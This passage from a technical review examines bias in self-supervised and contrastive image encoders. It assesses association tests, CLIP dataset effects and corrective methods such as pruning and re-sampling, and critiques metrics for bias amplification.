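| SwAV | Mixed | 200 | 4,096 | 73.9 | 6 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 200 | 4,096 | 66.6 | 9 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 200 | 256 | 67.7 | 10 |
| BYOL | Contrastive | 200 | 4,096 | 71.6 | 10 |
| NPID | Contrastive | 200 | 256 | 56.6 | 11 |
| MoCo v1 | Contrastive | 200 | 256 | 61.0 | 12 |
| Supervised | Supervised | 90 | 256 | 74.1 | 8 |
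| Random weights | Untrained | – | – | – | 10 |

The paper's text gives the contrastive range as 8 to 12, but its chart shows 9 to 12, the range used here. The five contrastive networks average 10.4 associations, compared with 5.0 for the five geometric and clustering networks. Sirotkin and colleagues tested this difference by shuffling the labels "contrastive" and "non-contrastive" among the ten networks, and got a p-value of 0.049. They conclude that contrastive models are more prone to absorbing biased associations from their data.

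That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because it averages p-values calculated at many detection thresholds, and such an average can understate the true p-value by a factor of up to two. Shuffling also treats the ten networks as independent, although MoCo v2 is MoCo v1 with some of SimCLR's design choices added.

Testing for relative amplification means comparing the contrastive networks with the supervised one. The gap between them is much smaller, at 10.4 against 8, and there is only one supervised network. Each trained network also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much its count would change if it were retrained.

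### Ten associations in an untrained network

The network with random weights had not been trained on any photographs, yet it had ten associations, more than the supervised network. Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test images caused this. Photographs representing pleasant things tend to be brighter than those representing unpleasant things, and photographs of light-skinned people are brighter than those of dark-skinned people. A network that responds only to brightness would therefore appear to associate light skin with pleasantness.

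To check, they scrambled the pixels of the target images, which keeps only the mix of colours and brightness. Of 13 associations found in the random network, 11 remained after scrambling, and one of them, which links Abraham Lincoln rather than Donald Trump with pleasantness, became more significant.

Many of the associations in the contrastive networks could have the same origin. The five networks have 52 associations in total, and 29 of these are among the ten that the random network has. Without those ten, the contrastive networks have 3 to 5 associations each, averaging 4.6, while the supervised network has 5. The geometric and clustering networks average 2.6. So the difference between contrastive and supervised training disappears, and the difference between contrastive training and the other self-supervised methods shrinks from 5.4 associations to 2.

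This correction is crude because leaving out the association between White people and pleasantness removes any bias the network learned along with the effect of brightness. But by the raw counts, an untrained network would rank as more biased than a supervised one.

Counting only stereotyped associations also makes the supervised network look less biased. At the same strictness, it had about six associations in the opposite direction, including one between Black people and pleasantness. Counting both directions for every network gives the supervised network about 14 associations, the same as the average for the contrastive networks.

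The 39 tests also aren't independent, because twenty of them use the same four sets of 20 photographs, of White men, White women, Black men and Black women. These twenty tests supply 43 of the 52 associations in the contrastive networks. One oddity in the photographs, such as brighter lighting in the set of White women, could therefore produce several detections. Some other tests can't produce a detection at this threshold. The disability test, for example, has four photographs in each of its two target sets, and eight photographs can be split into two equal sets in only 70 ways, so its p-value can't fall below 0.014.

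### How the counts change from layer to layer

Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the tests on earlier layers. The first layer of a trained network had between 7 and 14 associations, many of them linking skin tone or weight with pleasantness. Early layers detect simple features such as edges and colours, so brightness probably explains many of these too. After the second block of layers, every network had four or five associations, and most of these were the same across networks. The networks differed more in later layers. The number of associations generally rose towards the end of the contrastive networks, but the rotation network had none in its final layer.

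Whether contrastive or supervised networks show more associations depends on which of the last two layers one measures. In the last block before the final layer, the supervised network had 9 associations and the contrastive networks had 5 to 9, with an average of 7.4. The final layer has no trained weights and only averages each feature over the whole image. If contrastive training made networks more biased than supervised training does, one would expect the difference to appear before the averaging as well as after it. The averaging also raised the random network's count from 3 to 10, so it seems to make the test more sensitive to overall colour and brightness.

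### Whether the contrastive loss explains the differences

All the trained networks learned from the same images, so differences in the data can't explain why ODC had 2 associations and MoCo v1 had 12. But the networks differ in more than their losses, so the losses may not fully explain the gap either.

Training time alone probably doesn't explain the result. The contrastive networks all trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and the geometric ones for 70 or 105, but ODC trained for 440. Batch size doesn't explain it either, since the contrastive networks with batches of 256 had 10 to 12 associations and those with batches of 4,096 had 9 or 10. Stronger image alterations don't seem to add associations. MoCo v2 uses more of them than MoCo v1 and had two fewer associations, but it also has a new projection head.

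A network's accuracy might affect how many associations it shows, because it can associate men with offices only if it can tell both apart from other things. Sirotkin and colleagues point out that accuracy and the number of associations don't rise together. For example, the relative location network has 12 associations with an accuracy of only 49.3%. But none of the three geometric networks associated flowers with pleasantness at the 0.01 threshold, while all the others except the random one did. The final layers of the geometric networks may be too specialised in solving puzzles to represent what a photograph shows. If so, the rotation network's count of zero reflects poor features rather than fairness.

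The best evidence that the loss has an effect is the comparison of NPID and ODC. They are about equally accurate (56.6% and 57.7%) and both pass the flower test, but NPID had 11 associations and ODC had 2. Excluding the associations that the random network shares, NPID had 5 and ODC still had 2. However, this is only one pair of networks, and ClusterFit, which uses clusters like ODC, also had 5 after the same exclusion.

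SimCLR pushes different photographs apart even when they look alike, and BYOL doesn't compare different photographs at all. Sirotkin and colleagues are therefore not quite right to suggest that a contrastive loss makes images of a group and an attribute more similar if they already look alike.

Cropping is a more plausible cause. Two crops of a photograph of a man at a desk may show mostly the man and mostly the desk, and the loss rewards the network for giving them similar vectors. Over many photographs, this could teach the network which people and objects tend to appear together. Supervised training doesn't reward this directly. If cropping is the cause, contrastive networks trained only with crops that keep most of the image should show weaker associations between men and careers. Researchers could test this without changing the data.

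### Training data and associations in CLIP models

Sirotkin and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the training method. The more recent *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models, which all learn from images and captions with a contrastive loss. These models varied in training data (26 datasets), architecture (55 types) and size (102 million to 5 billion parameters).

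The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. Every test measured associations with pleasantness, using images, text or both. The targets were flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and people who differed in race, gender or age. About 79% of the effect sizes were in the same direction as the associations people usually show.

Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influence of the dataset from that of its size, the model's size and the architecture. They compared each family of datasets with CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned images in which a generic marker replaces people's names. A coefficient of 0.4 means the effect size was 0.4 higher than with CC12M, with the other factors held constant.

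| Dataset family | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's WebImageText | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

All eight coefficients were significant at 0.01, but architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. DFN, the dataset with the highest coefficient, consists of images and captions that a neural network selected for quality. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters most, and that this kind of automated filtering worsens societal biases.

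The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. The regression combines all 26 tests, and eight of them involve flowers, insects, instruments and weapons instead of people. Average effect sizes were 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, but only 0.25 for race, 0.36 for gender and 0.01 for age. Models with larger effects in the tests without people tended to be more accurate on a set of 35 image tasks, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. DFN's coefficient could therefore be high partly because its models recognise flowers and weapons better. Separate regressions for the tests of race, gender and age would show how much of the coefficient comes from associations about people.

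The pattern for people was much less consistent. For race, more accurate models showed larger effects only when both the targets and the attributes were images (a correlation of 0.35). For gender, where models were expected to associate women with pleasantness, two of the four correlations were negative, so more accurate models favoured men more in those cases. These results do not show whether any of the scores predicts how a model treats people in use.

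The regression also can't identify which property of a dataset raises the scores. CC12M differs from the others in its removal of names, its filtering, its sources and how often each group appears. Ghate and colleagues think that removing names may have reduced the associations, but leave this for later work. They didn't measure how common each group was in any dataset, so the coefficients can't be read as effects of imbalance.

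Every model in this study is contrastive, so the study shows that association scores vary with the data under one kind of loss, but not that they would vary less under another. Testing for relative amplification would require training SimCLR and a supervised network on several versions of one dataset. Changing the share of women in the dataset, while keeping the settings they appear in the same, would test the effect of rarity. Changing how many of the office photographs show women, while keeping the total number of women the same, would test the effect of stereotyped portrayal. If SimCLR's effect sizes rose more than the supervised network's in either experiment, the contrastive method would be amplifying that skew.

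## What corrective methods show about the cause

Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the damage from imbalanced pretraining, and each can also be used to test a possible cause. If overfitting on rare images causes the damage, a method that reduces overfitting should reduce the damage. But a method can help without acting on the cause. The most useful tests therefore also apply the method to balanced data, where there is no imbalance to correct, but few tests include this step.

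### Reducing overfitting on rare images

Liu and colleagues designed a regulariser to curb SimSiam's overfitting on rare images. They based it on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method for finding network weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly.

Without labels, the program first has to guess which images are rare. It pretrains a network in the usual way, then estimates how crowded the representation space is around each image and gives the image an importance of

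$$w_i = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\big(f(x_i) - f(x_j),\, h\big)\Big)^{-\alpha}$$

K is a bell-shaped function of width h, so the sum is large when many other images have similar vectors. With α = 1.2, the value for CIFAR-10, an image in a region ten times sparser gets about 16 times the importance.

In each training step, the program then uses these values to find the small shift in the network's weights that would most increase the importance-weighted loss. It calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss at the shifted weights and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Rare images have more influence on the shift but no extra weight in the ordinary loss.

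The table shows the results for SimSiam on CIFAR-10 with five rare classes. Overfitting here means how much higher the pretraining loss is on new images than on training images.

| Pretraining | Accuracy (%) | Overfitting, common classes | Overfitting, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 84.3 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| Imbalanced, ordinary SAM | 84.7 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| Imbalanced, weighted SAM | 85.6 | 0.037 | 0.066 |
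| Balanced | 85.8 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

Weighted SAM recovered 1.3 of the 1.5 points lost to imbalance, but it removed only about a third of the extra overfitting on rare classes. Part of the gain is probably unrelated to imbalance. Imbalance had barely changed MoCo v2's fine-tuned accuracy on other photo collections, yet weighted SAM still raised it by about a point, to 81.4%. Weighted SAM wasn't tested on balanced data, which would show how much of the benefit is general.

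The best evidence for overfitting as a cause is that weighted SAM was 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary SAM on CIFAR-10, although both scores vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The accuracy is also an average over all ten classes, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much the rare classes gained.

The method may also miss the groups that merging affects most. If the vectors of 50 automobiles lie among those of 5,000 trucks, that region is crowded, so the method gives the automobiles low importance.

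### Putting more emphasis on rare images

Boosted contrastive learning, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the training loss to look for rare images. Networks tend to learn rare images late, so the loss on those images stays high for longer. The method tracks each image's loss over training and alters high-loss images more strongly. This makes their views harder to match and increases their influence on training.

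Maity and colleagues tested it by repeating their CIFAR-10 experiment three times with one class cut to 1% of its images. When automobiles were rare, their distance ratio with trucks rose from 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 would mean no merging. When trucks were rare, it rose from 0.83 to 0.90. The accuracy lost to imbalanced pretraining fell from 9.5 to 5.3 points for automobiles and from 7.9 to 3.7 for trucks.

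The method removed about a fifth of the merging when automobiles were rare and two fifths when trucks were, but around half of the accuracy loss in both cases. This fits the earlier evidence that merging explains only some of the errors. Stronger alterations could have improved the features of rare images in ways that the average distance between classes doesn't capture.

The correction might be incomplete for at least two reasons. The method may miss some of the rare images, or 50 photographs may contain too little variety however much weight they get. One could distinguish these explanations by using the class labels to give every automobile 100 times the weight of a truck during pretraining. If the ratio stayed near 0.83, scarcity would be the likelier cause, but if it rose close to 1, the original problem would be too little weight.

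### Strengthening weak features

According to the theory of Liao and colleagues, rare features tend to end up with small weights in the network. Pruning can counteract this, although it normally means removing small weights to reduce the computation a network needs. In *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning* (2021), Jiang and colleagues used pruning this way by training a network to match a pruned copy of itself. The outputs of the two versions tend to differ most for rare images, so those images contribute more to the loss.

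Liao and colleagues analyse a slightly different version. In each round of training, the program switches off the neurons with the smallest weights. It runs all the images through the reduced network to calculate the gradient, then switches the neurons back on and updates the whole network. If the switched-off neurons represent a rare feature, images with that feature have a higher loss, so training strengthens the feature.

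They prove that, with pruning, the strength of a rare feature no longer has to depend on how common it is. The number of neurons guaranteed to specialise in it also rises, to about what it would be if all features were equally common. The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons that represent the rare feature and that all other features have similar strengths.

Their experiments used linear probes on long-tailed image datasets. In the table, imbalance is the size of the most common class divided by that of the rarest. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the most common fifth of the classes and the rarest fifth.

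| Dataset | Imbalance | Accuracy (%), without → with pruning | Gap (points), without → with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.9 → 91.5 | 1.54 → 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 79.3 → 84.9 | 3.42 → 2.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 3.92 → 3.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2 → 81.3 | 5.69 → 5.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 51.2 → 56.3 | 2.45 → 1.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 49.3 → 56.1 | 4.95 → 2.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1 → 54.9 | 7.11 → 4.38 |
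| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2 → 65.1 | 8.47 → 7.21 |

The first row shows results on balanced data, a control that weighted SAM lacks. Pruning added only 0.6 points there, compared with 5.7 to 8.0 points on the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10. However, the long-tailed versions are normally also much smaller (about 12,400 images instead of 50,000 at an imbalance of 100), so pruning may help because there are few images rather than because the classes are imbalanced.

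The accuracy gaps between common and rare classes are a better test of the theory, and the results are mixed. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100, accuracy rose by 7 points while the gap hardly changed. Common classes must have gained about as much as rare ones, so strengthening rare features can't be the main reason for the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank by 38% at the same imbalance, which fits the theory much better. Liao and colleagues didn't measure distances between classes, so it isn't clear whether pruning reduces merging.

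A network can also learn a feature well enough but represent it on the wrong scale. In *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, Ramapuram and colleagues narrowed the gaps between subgroups by updating only the statistics in the batch normalisation formula,

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of an internal value x in the data the network has seen. If most of those data come from one group, another group's values may be too high or too low for the next layer to use. The experiment didn't vary the pretraining data, though, so the wrong scale may have another cause.

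### Equalising the groups

The simplest remedy is to change how often each group appears in pretraining. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, tried this with SimSiam on five datasets that contain spurious correlations. In Waterbirds and MetaShift (photographs of cats and dogs), the background usually correlates with the animal. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender. In Coloured MNIST, the colour of each digit correlates with its class, and in Spurious CIFAR-10, the colour of lines on each image correlates with the image's class.

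They re-sampled each dataset in three ways. Downsampling discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, upsampling repeats images from small groups, and the third method matches the group proportions of the validation data. They then trained a linear probe on balanced labels and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. The table gives the original accuracy (%) and the change in points.

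| Dataset | Original | Downsampling | Upsampling | Matching validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | +0.3 | +4.1 | −1.7 |
| Coloured MNIST | 75.4 | −10.6 | −5.3 | −8.7 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 | −3.8 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | −14.4 | −19.4 | −8.3 |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +3.0 |

Only six of the 15 changes were improvements. The earlier workshop version of the research, *Exploring Spurious Learning in Self-Supervised Representations* (2022), also found no consistent benefit, but its individual results were quite different. In that paper, downsampling MetaShift cut worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to zero.

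Downsampling is not a fair test of whether group proportions cause the harm, even though its results seem to suggest they don't. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so equalising the four groups leaves 224 of the original 4,795. Any benefit from better proportions has to outweigh the loss of 95% of the data.

Upsampling is more informative because it raises a small group's share without changing its number of distinct images. If share alone caused the harm, upsampling should help fairly reliably, but it didn't. It helped most on CelebA, the largest dataset, where even small groups have many different images to repeat. This suggests that a scarcity of distinct images matters, although scarcity can't easily explain the drop on Coloured MNIST, which is also large.

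Two of the datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift, are poor tests of any cause. Both tasks have two classes, so guessing would score 50%. Across several versions of the linear probe, SimSiam's average accuracy was only 51% to 52% on Waterbirds and 54% to 60% on MetaShift. Changing the proportions of the groups can't reveal much when the encoder has learned so little about the animals.

### Image alterations and late layers

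Hamidieh and colleagues blame the image alterations instead. A tight crop of either a water bird or a land bird on water may contain only water, so the two groups can look the same even if they are equally common in the data.

To measure this, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish two groups using CLIP features, then tested it on altered images. On Waterbirds, it confused groups with the same background but different kinds of bird 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.2% for groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds. Alterations also hid the class more often than the spurious feature in the other three datasets they measured, though the difference on MetaShift was small (16.3% against 13.6%).

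A toy model shows how this could affect a representation. Four groups of equal size combine two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. Let ρ be the strength of the links between images that share both features, s between images that share only the background, c between images that share only the kind of bird, and γ between images that share neither. The strengths of the two features in the representation are then

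$$\text{background: } \sqrt{\rho + s - c - \gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{bird: } \sqrt{\rho + c - s - \gamma}$$

Suppose s = 0.25, c = 0.11, γ = 0.08 and ρ = 0.5. The background then has a strength of 0.75 and the bird 0.53, so the background dominates even without any imbalance. But a probe trained on balanced labels could still use the weaker feature to identify birds, so the model explains why that feature is weak better than it explains why the probe fails.

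Hamidieh and colleagues altered the network's late layers rather than trying the more obvious experiment of pretraining with crops that always keep the bird. In the workshop paper's earlier experiments with SimSiam on Coloured MNIST, information about colour fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. Their method passes one view of an image through the ordinary encoder and the other through a copy with damaged late layers. Training makes the two outputs match, which discourages the encoder from relying on features that only the late layers provide.

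The workshop paper damaged these layers by resetting them to random values or by pruning their small weights. Resetting raised worst-group accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 37.6% to 42.4% but lowered it on MetaShift from 27.7% to 18.6%. The paper reports no resetting results for the other datasets, so it's hard to conclude that resetting helps.

Pruning did better in the 2024 experiments, raising worst-group accuracy on all five datasets, by 2.4 to 37.3 points with SimSiam and by 2.1 to 13.8 points with SimCLR. The largest gain was on MetaShift, where pruning had reduced worst-group accuracy in the workshop paper. Hamidieh and colleagues report the best of several pruning settings, which makes a high result more likely.

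Their measurements only partly support the explanation based on alterations. They repeated the confusion test on SimSiam's representations of Waterbirds. With pruning, confusion between different birds on the same background barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%), even though worst-group accuracy rose by 8 points. Confusion between the same kind of bird on different backgrounds rose from 9.4% to 13.5%, which suggests that the encoder relied a little less on the background.

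### Changing the comparisons between groups

The negatives in contrastive learning can also lead a network to represent group membership. If a woman's photograph has many men among its negatives, recognising gender helps to pick out the other view of it. In 2021, Ma and colleagues proposed conditional contrastive learning, which draws the pairs from people with the same value of a sensitive attribute. If that attribute is gender, a woman's negatives are all women, so recognising gender no longer helps. Maity and colleagues suggest combining this kind of change with extra weight for rare groups, but both normally require group labels.

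Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, adapted supervised contrastive learning in a similar way and also normalised the loss separately for each group. They report fairer classifiers with little loss of accuracy. A self-supervised version of their method restricts the negatives to the same group but doesn't need labels for the task.

A remedy from July 2026 goes further. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, require the vectors of every group to follow the same distribution, such as an even spread over a sphere. In simplified form, the loss is

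$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{views}} + \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} D(X_b, Y) + \alpha\, D(X, Y)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the views of an image together. X_b is the distribution of vectors in group b, X is the distribution for all groups combined, Y is the target, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum weights every group equally, whatever its size. If all groups match the target exactly, a vector contains no information about which group it came from.

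Nicollier and colleagues compared these methods by training classifiers on frozen encoders. The CelebA classifiers predict whether annotators called a face attractive and whether it has a big nose. The equalised-odds gap measures how differently a classifier treats examples from two groups when their true labels are the same. The groups are men and women in CelebA and the two backgrounds in Waterbirds. Each cell gives accuracy (%), then the gap in points.

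| Pretraining | Attractive | Big nose | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 82.4, 21.4 | 84.4, 24.6 | 83.8, 33.8 |
| Supervised, fair contrastive loss | 82.5, 16.6 | 83.6, 12.4 | 79.4, 34.3 |
| Self-supervised, no correction | 80.1, 31.4 | 82.2, 27.0 | 73.4, 52.6 |
| Self-supervised, negatives from same group | 80.4, 20.4 | 82.3, 19.1 | 74.2, 47.2 |
| Self-supervised, matched distributions | 75.7, 6.5 | 81.5, 3.6 | 78.3, 8.1 |

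With negatives from the same group, the gap was about a third smaller on CelebA and a tenth smaller on Waterbirds, and accuracy didn't drop. The choice of negatives therefore seems to matter, but most of the gap remained. The comparison is imperfect because the uncorrected model spreads out its vectors by matching distributions instead of using negatives.

Matching distributions within each group reduced the gaps much more. It lowered accuracy on CelebA's attractiveness label by 4.4 points, probably because gender helps to predict that label. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

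These results also show that merging groups of people can help. The method makes the overall distributions of men and women as similar as possible, and its classifiers treat the two groups more equally.

### When the correction wears off

Nicollier and colleagues also used their method to train an encoder on CelebA from random weights. After 49 passes through the data, it predicted attractiveness with 72.0% accuracy and a gap of 3.2 points. After 75 passes, accuracy was almost the same (72.1%), but the gap had grown to 7.3 points. After 200 passes, accuracy was 75.8% and the gap was 31.7 points, about as large as the uncorrected model's gap in the table.

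All three results come from the same training run, with the same correction applied throughout. The gap grew almost tenfold while accuracy rose by less than 4 points. Getting the fair version would require stopping training early, and choosing when to stop requires labels for both gender and attractiveness.

Nicollier and colleagues suggest that the projection head may be responsible, because it could remove information about gender while the encoder keeps it. Results on Coloured MNIST give this some support. After training with matched distributions on a sphere, a classifier could still identify the background colour from the encoder's representation 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

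Measuring the gap at the head's output and in the encoder throughout training would test this explanation. If the gap stayed small at the head's output but grew in the encoder, the head would be the likely reason. If it grew in both, the method would have failed to match the distributions.

### Which explanations gain support

These experiments most strongly support the explanation that rare features are weak. Pruning helped far more with long-tailed data than with balanced data, and it narrowed the gap between common and rare classes on CIFAR-100. The normalisation result also suggests that some of the missing information is still in the network. The CIFAR-10 gaps are the main evidence against this explanation.

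Overfitting probably contributes, but the evidence is weaker without a test of weighted SAM on balanced data. Upsampling corrects a group's share but often made things worse, which is some evidence against the idea that the share is enough to cause the harm. A lack of distinct images can't be the whole cause either, because boosted contrastive learning reduced merging without adding any images.

The contrastive loss seems to be at most a partial cause. Changing the negatives removed only part of the gap, and constraining the loss's output didn't keep the encoder fair. Image alterations remain a plausible cause, but none of these studies tested them directly.

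Most tests of remedies for class imbalance report only average accuracy, but a remedy can raise the average without helping rare classes catch up, as pruning did on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance of 100. Of the remedies here, only boosted contrastive learning was tested for how far apart a rare class and a similar common class end up.

Self-supervision compares less favourably with supervised training in these results than in those on class imbalance. In the table of equalised-odds gaps, the uncorrected self-supervised model has a larger gap than the supervised one on all three tasks, although the difference on the big-nose task is within the noise. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise found that ordinary SimSiam had lower worst-group accuracy than supervised pretraining. Labels may help here because they indicate whether the bird or the background matters.

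Neither comparison establishes relative amplification, because neither measures how much each method would improve with balanced data. SAM, pruning and re-sampling could help here, since all three work with supervised training and researchers could apply the same correction to both kinds of model. If a correction recovered much more accuracy on rare groups in the self-supervised model than in the supervised one, after subtracting its benefit on balanced data, the cause it acts on would be reducing accuracy more in the self-supervised model.

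## How to measure amplification

Researchers have designed several metrics for amplification in classifiers, which output countable labels. A pretrained encoder outputs vectors instead, so one can either train a classifier on the vectors and apply these metrics to its predictions, or measure the vectors directly. Both approaches can give misleading results.

### Comparing predictions with the training data

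Most of these metrics build on one that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced for classifiers that label photographs. They define the bias of an activity o towards a group g as the group's share of the people shown doing it:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together. They calculate this share from the training labels (b*) and again from the model's predictions on new images (b̃). Amplification is the average increase over the pairs in which the group starts out overrepresented:

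$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\; b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \big(\tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\big)$$

|O| is the number of activities and |G| the number of groups, so with two groups the formula counts the one with more than half. In a set of photographs called imSitu, women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, an increase of 0.18. The average over 212 activities was 0.050. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people, so the strongest skews grew most.

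If 85% of the surgeons in a dataset are men, and 92% of the people a model labels as surgeons are men, the score is the difference, 0.07. The score doesn't show what went wrong, because different errors can produce it. For example, a test set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women might include 850 male and 150 female surgeons. One model recognises everyone's gender and all the male surgeons but only 74 of the female ones, so 850 of the 924 people it labels as surgeons are men, which is 92%. Another model recognises all 1,000 surgeons but labels 70 of the female surgeons as men, so it counts 920 of the 1,000 as men, which is also 92%.

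Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate these two cases. Their formula is

$$\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t} \big[\,y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\big]$$

where a is a group and t is a task, such as labelling surgeons. The value of y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. The change Δ has two versions:

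$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\hat T_t \mid A_a) - P(T_t \mid A_a) & \text{(group affects task)} \\ P(\hat A_a \mid T_t) - P(A_a \mid T_t) & \text{(task affects group)} \end{cases}$$

Hats mark predictions. The table gives the scores for the two invented models.

| Metric | Misses female surgeons | Labels female surgeons as men |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 metric | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Directional, gender affects job | 0.004 | 0 |
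| Directional, job affects gender | 0 | 0.07 |

The directional metric identifies the right error in each case, but the sizes of its scores are hard to compare. The first model misses half the female surgeons but scores only 0.004, because the formula divides by all 10,000 women, most of whom aren't surgeons. The score for a rare job can therefore be small even when the model makes serious errors.

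The distinction also matters in real data. In COCO, another set of labelled photographs, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards and 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men (0.20% instead of 0.32%), but its gender predictions leaned too far towards men when a keyboard was present. They argue that most systems shouldn't predict gender at all, which would remove this kind of amplification.

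### Base rates, balanced data and errors that cancel out

The 2017 metric also doesn't account for how common each group is overall. Men are about 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of the people shown with ovens, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The metric still treats ovens as skewed towards men, because 56% is more than half. When the model exaggerated the association with women, its score was −0.10, which wrongly indicates that it reduced the bias. The directional metric avoids this mistake by comparing how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance.

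Both metrics can also fail when the labels are balanced. If half the people cooking are women, neither gender has more than half, so the 2017 metric is zero whatever the model predicts. When the directional metric measures the effect of the task on gender, the changes for men and women cancel exactly. When it measures the effect of gender on the task, they cancel if the two groups are the same size and the model predicts the task about as often as it occurs.

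Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give an example of what such a score can miss. If the women cooking usually wear hairnets and the men don't, and nobody has labelled the hairnets, a model could learn to associate hairnets with both cooking and women. It could then overpredict women in the kitchen, even though the labels were perfectly balanced.

This seriously limits the use of these metrics in research on pretraining, where the standard way to isolate the encoder is to train a probe on balanced labels. With balanced labels, they would have no skew to measure, even if imbalanced pretraining had badly damaged the representation of a rare group. They also need the group to be separate from the task label, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments automobiles are both the group and a class to be predicted.

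Counting labels has another drawback that matters especially for merging. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, study software that grades science answers, and define amplification as the gap between native speakers and English learners in predicted high scores minus the same gap in the human scores. They show that this equals

$$(\mathrm{FP}_{\text{native}} - \mathrm{FP}_{\text{learner}}) + (\mathrm{FN}_{\text{learner}} - \mathrm{FN}_{\text{native}})$$

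where FP is the share of a group whose low-scoring answers the model marks as high, and FN is the share whose high-scoring answers it marks as low. (Their "native" group is everyone not classified as an English learner.) The split is useful because it shows whether the model is too generous to one group or too harsh on the other.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose merging makes a classifier label 76 female surgeons as dentists and 76 female dentists as surgeons. The number of women in each job stays the same, so the amplification is zero, although half of the female surgeons now have the wrong label. Error rates for each group would reveal the problem.

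### Predictability and combinations of attributes

Tokas and colleagues try to solve the problem with balanced data by measuring how well a second model, called an attacker, can predict one variable from another. For the effect of gender on the task, one attacker predicts the true task labels from gender and another predicts the model's task labels from gender. If the quality of their predictions is Ψ_D and Ψ_M, the score is

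$$\mathrm{DPA} = \frac{\Psi_M - \Psi_D}{\Psi_M + \Psi_D}$$

The metric from Tokas and colleagues lies between −1 and 1. Because a model's mistakes make its labels harder to predict, they first flip true labels at random until these are as inaccurate as the model's. An older metric, leakage amplification, uses attackers in a similar way, but it takes the plain difference and doesn't separate the two directions.

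Dividing by the sum makes the score relative. Tokas and colleagues argue that a model that raises a bias from 0 to 0.05 is more worrying than one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. Under their formula, the first case scores 1 and the second about 0.03. The paper gives about 0.06 for the second case, but that is the increase divided by the original bias rather than by the sum. A rise from 0 to 0.001 would also score 1, so the maximum score doesn't necessarily mean a large bias.

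The measure of the attacker's quality also matters, and accuracy is a poor choice for rare jobs. In the example with 1,000 surgeons among 20,000 people, the most accurate guess for both men and women is "not a surgeon", so a score based on accuracy depends only on how many people the model labels as surgeons. A model that misses 76 women gets the same score as one that misses 76 men, although the first increases the skew and the second reduces it.

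Measuring attributes one at a time can also miss a bias that appears in combinations. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) point out that "unloading" and "indoors" are each skewed towards men in imSitu, but unloading indoors is skewed towards women, who are often shown with laundry or dishes. In a synthetic experiment, they balanced three attributes individually but not in combination. The usual metrics came to zero, but the model raised the skew of one pair from 0.80 to 0.92 and of another from 0.80 to 0.99.

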